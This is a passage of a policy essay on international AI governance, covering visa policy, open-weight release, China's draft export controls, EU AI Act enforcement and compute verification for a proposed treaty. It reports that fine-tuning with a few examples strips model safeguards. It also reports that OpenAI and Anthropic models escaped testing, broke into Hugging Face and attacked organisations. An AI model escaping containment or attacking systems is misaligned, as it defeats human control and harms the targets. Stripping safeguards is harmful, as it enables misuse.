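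A club could try to use this concentration by refusing visas, but doing so would hurt its own laboratories, which employ many of the people it would exclude. Those people would also take their skills to a rival. American policy has wavered accordingly. In May 2025 the secretary of state promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of some Chinese students, but by August the president said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. In September the United States put a $100,000 fee on many new applications for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire foreign specialists. China introduced a visa for young scientists and engineers the following month.

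Stopping people from leaving is harder still for a democracy. The American chip rules of October 2022 did require US citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping certain Chinese plants make advanced chips. There were few such plants, so the government could tell who worked at them, but AI researchers can work from almost anywhere and for many more employers.

China has fewer legal obstacles to restricting researchers' travel. According to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime*, a law firm's note, Chinese regulations now give the government an express legal basis for restricting its nationals' travel abroad in cases involving technology exports. Such limits can slow the spread of new methods, but they do not give a country a way to make other countries follow its rules.

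### Should developers publish their weights?

Gomes argues for open release mainly on behalf of countries with little compute. He cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offered the chips that AI needs. China and the United States had 49 of these better-equipped regions and the rest of the world had 52. A government without such chips can't train a large model, but it can download a small one, adapt it to local languages and keep its citizens' data at home. No foreign official can switch that model off, a protection that Anthropic's Canadian customers lacked in June.

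Open weights also let outside researchers examine a model directly, without depending on its developer's permission.

The main argument against releasing weights is that anyone who has them can remove the model's safeguards. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a little more training can undo this. Gomes cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen examples can be enough to do so within minutes. He answers that closed models have the same weakness. In a 2024 experiment, researchers used a service that let customers adjust a closed OpenAI model to strip its safeguards with ten examples, for less than $0.20. He concludes that restricting open weights misses the real problem.

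The company behind a hosted model can inspect the examples a customer submits, close the account and repair the model for everyone. Anthropic, for example, added a new filter to Fable within weeks of a jailbreak. The publisher of an open-weight model can release a safer version, but people who want the old one will keep it.

Gomes also argues that restrictions push people towards suppliers and tools that nobody supervises. His evidence includes chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools. This evidence shows that people get around rules, but not what would happen if a leading developer stopped publishing. It is more convincing to argue simply that if one developer holds back, another may publish something similar a few months later.

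Whether a developer should release a model's weights therefore depends largely on what free models can already do. When a new model can do nothing dangerous that free models can't, keeping its weights private protects few people and deprives many of a useful tool. Releasing the first model with a new dangerous ability is riskier, because its developer cannot correct a mistake after publishing. Waiting a year would give defenders time to prepare, but it would leave countries that rely on free models further behind.

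### China's Announcement No. 48

Individual companies have made most decisions about publishing weights so far, but the Chinese government may now take a larger part. In July 2026, Chinese officials were considering whether to stop foreign users from downloading the most advanced Chinese models while still letting them use the models online, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026).

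A milder proposal followed on 16 October, when China's Ministry of Commerce, 商务部 (2026), and its science ministry issued Announcement No. 48. They proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of which concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The public had until 15 November to comment.

Companies could not export prohibited technologies and would need a licence to export restricted ones. Xinhua, the state news agency, lists AI-driven generation of malicious code among the prohibited technologies and AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities among the restricted ones. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), in the business publication Caixin (财新), gives the threshold for restricting large models as 2 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 both exceed that threshold, and 钛媒体 puts Qwen 3.8 at 3.5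 trillion.

Publishing weights would count as an export, but a ministry spokesperson said it would qualify for automatic licensing. Under that system, a company can essentially export as soon as it reports.

| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Model already published | Outside the controls |
| Publishing the weights of a new model | Export, with an automatic licence |
| Running the model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Export, which may qualify for an automatic licence |
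| Installing the model locally abroad in other cases | Export, requiring a licence |
| Offering the model online or through an app | Not an export of the model |
| Putting a light version on users' own devices | Not an export of the model |

China's draft is strictest when a foreign customer gets a private copy of a model, and it does not restrict online access. The United States, by contrast, restricted online access to Fable in June. China's approach makes sense for a government that wants to keep its leverage, because a developer can later withdraw an online service. The draft's lenient treatment of open release doesn't fit that logic, since publication gives everyone a copy.

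China has a commercial reason for the exception. Compliance Week calls open weights the country's most successful way of distributing its AI abroad, especially in poorer countries. The spokesperson also promised easier exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. This benefit is reserved for a club's members, but the spokesperson did not tie it to any safety rule.

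One part of the policy already applies. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any listed technology and name the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. They decide for themselves whether a technology is on the list. This arrangement lasts until the revised list takes effect.

A week later, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had completed registration with the commerce ministry for the open release and overseas licensing of several recent and forthcoming models, according to the financial outlet Yicai (第一财经) in *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). The ministry therefore now learns about some models before their release. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster described the result for MiniMax and DeepSeek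 as state approval for global use. Registration is not the same as permission, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill may not want to rely on that difference.

A limit based on parameters will be hard to maintain. A developer could stop at 1.9 trillion parameters to stay under it, much as Nvidia designed chips to fit under the American limits. Smaller models also keep improving, so an ability that needs 2.8 trillion parameters today may soon need far fewer. General models with dangerous skills are another problem, because the draft would ban exports of malware-writing technology but make it easy to publish a large model that might be able to write malware.

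If China adopts the draft, it could later slow the spread of its largest models by ending automatic licences for open release. Outsiders would keep every model they had already downloaded, so they would lose little at first. Their loss would grow as newer closed models surpassed those copies, unless developers elsewhere published good replacements.

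## The European Union's AI Act and foreign developers

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts pressure on sellers, whereas the American controls on chips and models put pressure on buyers. The Act sets conditions for selling AI to about 450 million people, much as the American regulator required American accounts from companies that wanted to list in New York. The outsider is a foreign developer, whose loss from exclusion (L) is the profit it would give up in Europe, minus what it could earn by using the same chips to serve customers elsewhere.

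### Whom the Act reaches

Article 2 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025), the EU's executive, interpret "placing on the market" broadly. The term includes offering a model through an app, a cloud service or a connection to other companies' software, and uploading the weights to a public site for Europeans to download.

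A developer can stay outside the Act by clearly excluding use of its model in the Union. Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou does this, and a company in Singapore builds the model into accounting software that it sells in Milan. Under the guidelines, the Singapore company takes on the developer's duties, including documenting how the model was trained, which would be hard for a company that had only downloaded it.

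The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the duties, which depend on the type of model.

| Type of model | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Free and open-source, below the top tier | Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data |
| Other general-purpose models | The same, plus technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model |
| The most advanced models, including open-source ones | All of the above, plus testing, reducing large-scale risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft |

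The law presumes that a model belongs in the top tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The cloud customer in the earlier example, who rented 10,000 H100s, would pass that point in about a month. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends.

### Fines and the option of leaving

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents, test models, order developers to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission note *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical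 discussions with developers the "first tool of choice", so these powers are mainly for cases where those discussions fail.

Whether the threat works depends on how much a developer sells in Europe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion and makes a 30% profit on its European sales before compliance costs. Complying costs €50 million a year, plus three weeks of European profit lost to later launches. If Europe provides 20% of turnover, the developer makes a €600 million profit there before compliance costs of about €85 million, so it stays in the European market.

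If Europe provides only 2%, the developer earns €60 million there and complying costs about €53 million. The maximum fine is still €300 million, because it depends on worldwide turnover. Even a 3% yearly chance of being wrongly fined that amount would cost €9 million a year on average, which is more than the roughly €7 million left after compliance, so the developer would do better to leave. Raising the fine would make such a developer more likely to leave, however careful it was.

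### When a market can export its rules

A developer that complies in Europe may still behave differently elsewhere. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) examines when companies apply European rules everywhere instead. The market has to be large, and its government needs the capacity to regulate and the will to write strict rules. Buyers must be unable to move somewhere with laxer rules. It must also be impractical for firms to make one version for Europe and another for everyone else.

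Privacy law is the usual example of the Brussels Effect. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that many multinationals found it more efficient to adopt standards like those in the EU's data protection law everywhere than to manage different rules in each country.

The condition about buyers explains why finance is harder to regulate this way. People can move money to a haven, as FATF found, but a hospital in Lyon can't relocate outside the EU to get a better chatbot.

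*Even Giants Need a Club* (Bach and Newman, 2005) had already argued that a large market gives a government only latent power. To use it, the government needs regulatory capacity, the ability to formulate, monitor and enforce rules. Bach and Newman were correcting accounts that relied on market size, including Oatley and Nabors's explanation of the Basel accord. They found that the United States long dominated securities regulation, while the EU was far more successful at getting other countries to adopt its approach to personal data. American dominance in securities could still reflect the size of the American stock market, so the data case is better evidence for their argument.

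The AI Office has a modest staff for its task. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. A report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommends that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

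Legal powers may help make up for the small staff. The Next Web reported that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. Since August, refusing to let the office evaluate a model has itself been grounds for a fine.

| Bradford's condition | Hosted models | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | Developers earn money from European customers | A developer that only gives weights away has little European income to lose |
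| Regulatory capacity | The AI Office can demand access and order withdrawal | The office can download and test the model itself, but cannot recall copies |
| Strict rules | Full duties for the most advanced models | The same for the most advanced models, lighter duties for others |
| Buyers who cannot move | European companies need a provider willing to serve them | Europeans can get a copy from anywhere |
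| No separate European version | True of training, but not of filters, features or launch dates | Everyone can download the same file |

For hosted models, whether the last condition holds depends on what a rule covers. Training a frontier model twice would cost far too much, so a developer that changes its training data to satisfy Europe changes the model for everyone. But it can easily turn off a feature for European users alone. European rules about training should therefore spread further than rules about features.

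### How developers responded

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, written by independent experts, that gives developers a standard way to comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that refuse must still comply and show by other means that they do. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that observers expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

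The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticized the rest for "overreach", as TechInformed reported. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code's measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025).

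No Chinese developer is on the list. This roughly fits the difference between hosted models and published weights. Meta was then the best-known American publisher of open weights, and the leading Chinese developers also publish theirs. Mistral publishes weights too, but it is a European company and can hardly avoid the European market.

Europeans have had to wait for some AI products, but the AI Act doesn't seem to be the main reason. In June 2026 Apple indefinitely delayed its new Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and said regulators had rejected all its proposals (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). Google kept its Gemini Spark agent out of the EU, Switzerland and Britain without giving a reason (Constantin, 2026, *Google adds three features to its AI plans*). The AI Act is unlikely to fully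 explain Google's decision, since it is not British or Swiss law.

*EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) suggests that some advanced models might reach Europe a few weeks late while developers finish the work of complying with the AI Act. A business that can wait loses little from the delay, but a security team might lose more.

The clearest worldwide change so far is a hidden watermark. The Act requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and Anthropic has committed to marking the output of new Claude models wherever it offers them. A single worldwide policy may have been simpler than marking only the text Anthropic sends to European customers, because the Act also covers foreign AI systems whose output people use in the Union, and text written in Chicago can easily end up in Berlin.

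Other developers have made smaller changes. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that OpenAI is publishing summaries of its training data, which people outside Europe can also read, and that Google and Meta said in July they would adopt watermarking tools. Meta was willing to follow this part of the European approach even though it had rejected the code for general-purpose models.

A study of a wider range of companies found few outside the EU that cite the Act. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, describes the Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies, only 13% of which had a formal framework for governing AI. Of those frameworks, 53% mentioned the Act, and 47% of the companies citing it had their headquarters outside the EU. That is roughly 96 non-EU companies, or about 3% of the sample. Many of them probably sell in Europe and have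 to follow the Act anyway.

### Accidents during testing

The first serious test of the Commission's new powers concerns models that got out of control while their developers were testing them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

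Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In its requests to leading developers, the Commission asks, among other things, whether they run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing their replies.

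Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not extend to testing "in real world conditions", and a model that breaks into a working company is clearly operating in those conditions. But the developers could answer that they never intended to test it there.

The Commission probably has a better argument about risk assessment. Its guidelines say that a model's life begins when its main training run starts, and that developers of the most advanced models must assess risks from then on. A developer could therefore have broken the rules by failing to foresee that a model might escape, even if the test itself was exempt. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

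The answer might also depend on whether each company was already selling the model involved. The exemption covers only the period before a model goes on the market, and the guidelines treat later versions developed from the same training run as the same model.

If the lawyers are right, the Act covers what developers sell but little of what they do beforehand. That would be a serious gap, because the strongest models are unreleased.

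### How far Europe can insist

The EU risks American retaliation when it punishes an American company. In 2025 the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. After the EU fined Google $1 billion under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web. Tariffs would hurt European exporters that have nothing to do with AI.

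Withdrawing a popular model would hurt Europeans more directly, since many businesses would have to replace it. Europe also wants access to American models, as its reaction to the June suspension showed, and the Commission has to consider that. Nordhaus's condition of low cost to members is therefore hard to meet.

American pressure hasn't stopped the Commission so far. It fined Google despite earlier American objections, and it is still preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. But opening an investigation is a small step. A large fine or an order to withdraw a widely used model would be much stronger evidence of how far the EU will go, and it has not yet imposed either under the AI Act.

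The EU has retreated on another part of the Act. In 2026 it postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, until December 2027. Systems built into regulated products have until August 2028. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the same package banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit content without consent, with the ban starting on 2 December 2026.

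The postponement is weak evidence that the EU gave in to Washington. According to Lawfare, the original proposal tied the delay to whether technical standards were ready and did not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The delay looks more like the capacity problem that Bach and Newman described, since the EU had passed the law before it had everything it needed to apply it.

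### Developers and governments outside the market

The Act gives other governments little reason to pass similar laws, because a Canadian developer has to follow it when selling in France, whatever the law in Canada. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* finds that few countries have imitated the Act. Peru has passed two AI laws that resemble the European approach, though analysts doubt that it can enforce them, and Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. The Basel capital rules spread further than the Act has, and investors helped them spread.

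A developer that sells nothing in Europe can largely ignore the Act. If it trained a frontier model for a foreign government, or used one only in its own business abroad, the Commission would have no sales to restrict, even if someone used the model to attack a hospital in Lyon.

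## What it would take to check compliance with limits on AI training

The European Commission finds out that a model has passed 10²⁵ training operations mainly because the developer reports it. Developers that sell in Europe have a reason to report honestly, since the Commission can fine them. A government that trained a model for its own use would not have that reason, so a club that wanted to limit training everywhere would need its own ways to check.

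In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty that depends on such checks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose leaders expect AI much smarter than people to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods. They want to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, and acknowledge that the political will is missing. Their draft is a useful test case even for someone who thinks a halt is unnecessary, because it gives numbers for what inspectors would have to find.

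The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers can train anything smaller without asking. People can keep using older models, but can train them further with at most 10²³ operations. The limits are strict enough that they would have banned the training of DeepSeek's V3 model, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

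Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The American rule on rented computing power starts at about 760 H100s.

### Why the limit is 16 chips

An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit values. Scher and colleagues assume that a training run achieves half of that, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then do

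16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.

At that speed they reach 10²² operations in about 7.3 days. Reaching 10²⁴ takes a hundred times as long, about two years. With 16-bit values the chips run at half the speed, so both times double. Larger groups of chips reach these totals much sooner if they are equally efficient.

| H100s in the group | Time to 10²² (monitored) | Time to 10²⁴ (banned) | Target for registering all such groups |
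|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

If the limit were 1,000 chips, an unmonitored owner could break the ban in under two weeks. With 100 chips it would take about four months, which may not give investigators enough time. With 16 it would take two years, and somebody would have a fair chance of noticing.

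The low limit also applies to people who don't train models. Running Kimi K3, for example, takes at least 18 H100s, so a company could run it only in a monitored facility.

### Six kinds of check

The draft combines several methods because none works at every scale, from a giant data centre to a few servers. It specifies that the treaty's central body would be funded by the members of its Executive Council, initially the United States and China. The other entries in the last column are inferred from who would do the work.

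| Method | Available in 2026 | Only proposed | What it reveals | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking new chips | Sales records, export filings, trade statistics | A register that follows every AI chip from the factory | Who received a chip | Chipmakers, sellers, governments |
| Reports by owners | Duties on some developers and some approved data centres | A list of every group above 16 chips, updated every 90 days | What owners declare | Owners |
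| Satellites and power use | Detection of large sites | Visits to all sites with unexplained power use | That a site exists, and its rough size | Governments and electricity companies |
| Inspections | Export-control visits | Permanent inspectors, and visits at 24 hours' notice | Which chips are there and what they are training | Mainly the United States and China |
| Devices on chips | Basic usage counters and security features | Tamper-resistant meters and off-switches | How much a chip calculates, and possibly what | Chipmakers, then their customers |
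| Interviews and whistleblowers | Legal protection in some countries | Interviews by foreign officials, asylum for informants | Secret projects and research | Governments |

Tracking works best on new chips, because few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think governments could track every new AI chip into a monitored facility and, if that failed, halt production. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate checks of existing paperwork as having low effectiveness and expect them to work mainly against unsophisticated offenders.

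A newer method can check roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and several servers together can narrow down the location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. H100 chips already have security features that could support this method. It can't locate a chip that is switched off in a warehouse, and it doesn't show what a running chip is calculating.

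Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. That is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, over 600 times the draft's limit. Even when analysts find a site, its size is uncertain. Cottier and Bye's highest estimate for the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia was almost four times their lowest. Power use alone doesn't show that a site is training AI, because a climate simulation can use as much electricity as a training run. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms.

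Inspectors can settle many of these doubts by visiting sites. Ansari classes physical inspection as ready to use, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitor over 700 nuclear facilities. But visits take a lot of staff, and inspectors can be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, in a scheme that allegedly included deceiving inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald recommend on-site visits mainly for high-risk exports, with cheaper checks elsewhere. They also suggest using accredited private auditors, but the United States does not yet have a system for accrediting them.

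Under the draft, a surprise inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so China and the United States could each block one on its own territory. Each country would still have its own intelligence services, and permanent inspectors would already be at the declared sites. But neither country would have the right to insist on inspecting an undeclared site in the other.

Devices on the chips could reduce the need for visits. The H100 already counts its own operations, but its designers meant the counters for finding faults, not for withstanding tampering by the chip's owner. One proposed design would spread 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, using about 0.5% of its transistors. Nobody has built a working version for this purpose. Ansari cites estimates that development would take 18 months to four years, and widespread use another four years. On those estimates, if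 work began in January 2027, the devices would be widespread between mid-2032 and 2035. Ansari thinks that sometime between 2032 and 2036, chipmaking may have spread too widely for governments to require the devices.

Monitoring equipment outside the chips may be ready sooner than mechanisms built into them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of all data that enters and leaves a cluster. Inspectors could use this evidence to check an owner's account of what the chips did, without relying on processors that both sides trust. The method does not cover clusters that the owner never declared.

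People may notice violations that monitoring equipment misses, especially research that needs few chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for officials to interview many of them. The draft lets a researcher's own government supervise the interview to prevent misconduct, but this would also make it harder for the researcher to speak freely. Protected reporting channels and asylum are therefore probably more useful than interviews.

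### Why finance is cheaper to monitor

FATF's evaluators need only a short visit to each country every decade or so, because they can read records from years before they arrived. Banks identify customers and record payments every day, for their own purposes as well as the regulator's.

Cloud companies' billing records are the closest equivalent to payment records, and Ansari considers them usable for monitoring now. A payment record shows the transaction that the rules cover, but a bill for 10,000 chips doesn't show whether the customer used them to train a model.

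Software can classify computing jobs by their use of power, memory and networks. In one test that Ansari cites, it recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. If inspectors used such software on 1,000 jobs, 10 of them training runs, and it classified 95% of each group correctly, it would flag nine or ten training runs and about 50 other jobs. That would be a useful first screening, but someone would still have to check about 60 jobs. Nobody has systematically tested the software against owners who try to disguise their jobs.

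A group of 10,000 H100s can pass the banned threshold in 28 hours, so inspectors who visit every ten years, or even every month, could easily miss the training run. The draft requires continuous monitoring instead. Suppose one American and one Chinese inspector are always on duty at a data centre. Covering every hour of the week takes about five people for each post, so ten in all. At $200,000 each, a figure invented for illustration, they would cost $2 million a year.

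That is 0.6% of the value of the chips at a site with 10,000 H100s, worth about $310 million at 2025 prices, but 64% at a site with 100. This is a good reason for the draft's proposal to move small groups of chips into larger shared facilities, where their owners could keep using them remotely.

Inspecting one data centre would take ten inspectors working 220 days a year each, or 2,200 days in total. By comparison, the five experts on a typical FATF team together spend about 50 days in a country each decade. Inspecting 500 such data centres would cost $1 billion a year, more than twice the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for the entire Bureau of Industry and Security in 2027. Cameras and sensors could cut the cost considerably once both sides trusted them.

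Banks spend far more than a billion dollars on compliance, but they spread the cost over millions of customers, while governments would have to pay for much of AI inspection from their own budgets. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects the cost of monitoring countries outside the agreement to deter small countries the most from joining. It proposes that richer members share the cost and do most of the early work.

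### Training is easier to see than everyday use

With the methods of 2025, chips that train a large model have to exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one. Inspectors could therefore restrict a data centre to running models by connecting its chips with cables too slow for training. Newer training methods need to exchange less data, which makes this safeguard less reliable.

Inspectors also have a simpler question to answer about training than about use. They need to know whether someone is training a new model above a certain size. To know whether people are using an existing model for something dangerous, inspectors would have to look at what users ask it, and millions of harmless users would object.

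In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined 20 ways of governing everyday AI use and found that 15 already have some commercial technology behind them. Companies that host models count the words each customer sends and receives, record which account made each request, filter answers and suspend users. Ansari considers bank transaction monitoring under FATF the closest existing model, since both involve huge numbers of small transactions that pass through private firms. None of the 20 methods was adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

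Computation used in training and computation used to answer questions are partly interchangeable, which matters for a treaty about training. A model can often do better if it spends longer on each question or makes many attempts. In Ansari's example, an ability that would normally take 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ in a model that does more work per answer. The draft's ban starts just above 10²⁴, but none of the training thresholds Ansari reviewed includes the extra work done per answer.

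Scher and colleagues accept that their plan mostly leaves everyday use alone. They justified this in August 2025 by saying existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Models have improved a great deal since, and each improvement before a treaty takes effect makes this assumption riskier.

### A fixed threshold gets weaker

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number needed falls threefold each year. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, and the draft treaty would have banned it. If the estimate is right, a developer could have matched V3 by December 2025, a month after the draft appeared, with 10²⁴ operations, which is within the draft's limit.

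To hold abilities constant, the treaty's central body would have to keep lowering the limits.

| Years after the start | Training limit with the same effect | Chip limit with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ operations | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |

After three years, inspectors would have to keep track of individual chips. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

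Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as limits fall, finding hidden facilities will be the first part of monitoring to become impossible, because a small facility looks like any other building. They think governments could still track new chips and watch declared facilities, although at greater cost. This seems right, and it means that a treaty is easiest to enforce if governments collect the chips before the limits get very low.

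The draft would therefore restrict research into better algorithms as well. Medium-sized training runs could use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors would read the code. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) develops this idea and suggests checking training data too, for instance by looking for AI-written text if the rules limit its use. Such checks could catch someone who uses a forbidden discovery in a large training run, but not a researcher who tests an idea on a few chips, so the research restrictions would depend heavily on informants.

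### Secrecy, sovereignty and chips already sold

Companies would have to show inspectors all the code and data for any monitored training run. Scher and colleagues say that inspectors could not take storage devices or data away, and that the central body would log who saw what. Those rules would help against a dishonest inspector, but the draft also requires the central body to pass everything it learns to the United States and China. So a French or Korean developer would have to trust both governments with information about its training methods.

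For military and intelligence sites, the draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access and relies more on technical checks. Governments would be unlikely to sign without this exception, but a state could most easily hide a secret project at these sites. Better privacy technology may ease the problem, but Ansari thinks perfect privacy and perfect verification will always conflict.

The objection about sovereignty is strongest against remote off-switches, which the draft lists among its possible methods. The Executive Council could use them to disable chips if it could not verify compliance. Its decisions need consensus, so the United States and China could each block a shutdown, but other countries would have no vote. The IAEA works with the consent of its member states and cannot switch off a reactor. Governments have more reason to worry about remote off-switches since Anthropic's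 customers lost access to two models in one evening in June 2026.

One reply is to require approval from a majority of a larger group of governments, though nobody has worked out the details. A treaty could also use location checks and inspectors instead of off-switches, which would give other countries less to fear.

The chips that companies have already sold are a more practical problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is. Epoch AI searched public sources for only the largest sites, and located facilities with about 15% of the chips.

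Governments could do much better than that, because they can demand sales records and search buildings. Most chips are in large data centres, so registration would cover the majority in its first days. The MIRI team adds that chips wear out and become obsolete, so any hidden stock would shrink unless its owner could buy replacements.

Governments could find 99% of the 20.2 million chips and still miss about 200,000. A state with half of those in one place could pass the banned threshold in under three hours if they were as fast as H100s. Wear would take years to remove that risk, and by then better algorithms would have reduced the number of chips the state needed.

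## Proposals for an AI club modelled on finance

FATF judges whether a country's own authorities supervise banks properly, rather than inspecting every bank itself. An AI club that worked this way would need far fewer international inspectors than the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, because national regulators would do most of the inspecting. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) named FATF as one possible model for an AI governance body, but left open how to get countries to take part. A month later, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed using trade to get them to join.

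### Certifying countries

Under the plan, an International AI Organization would write minimum safety standards and certify countries that put them into law and showed they could enforce them. The plan leaves out military AI, because Trager and colleagues expect arms control to take much longer.

The proposal sketches three kinds of licence that a certified country could require. A developer would need the first to train or release a given model above a threshold such as 10²⁴ operations. It would need the second to train at that scale at all, and getting it would depend on the developer's security and past conduct. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third, and would have to account for the chips they bought, refuse to serve unlicensed developers, and report customers who trained frontier models.

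Members would then bar AI products if any country in the supply chain lacked a certificate, and refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries. In the stronger version of the plan, a country would lose its certificate if it did not write both rules into its own law.

That last requirement is meant to solve the problem that defeated the Kerry Amendment. Members usually lose something by punishing an outsider, so each would rather leave it to the others. Under the stronger plan, a government that wanted to keep trading with an uncertified country would have to change the club's rules or leave the club. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one or two large markets did leave, others might follow until little of the club remained.

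Their closest precedent is aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well countries supervise their airlines. It can't ground airlines, but the American regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if the country falls short, and China and the EU have related policies. Trager and colleagues report that accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Much of the improvement is surely due to better aircraft, and airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes. The record is better evidence that countries will accept audits when their airlines need foreign airports than that audits prevent crashes.

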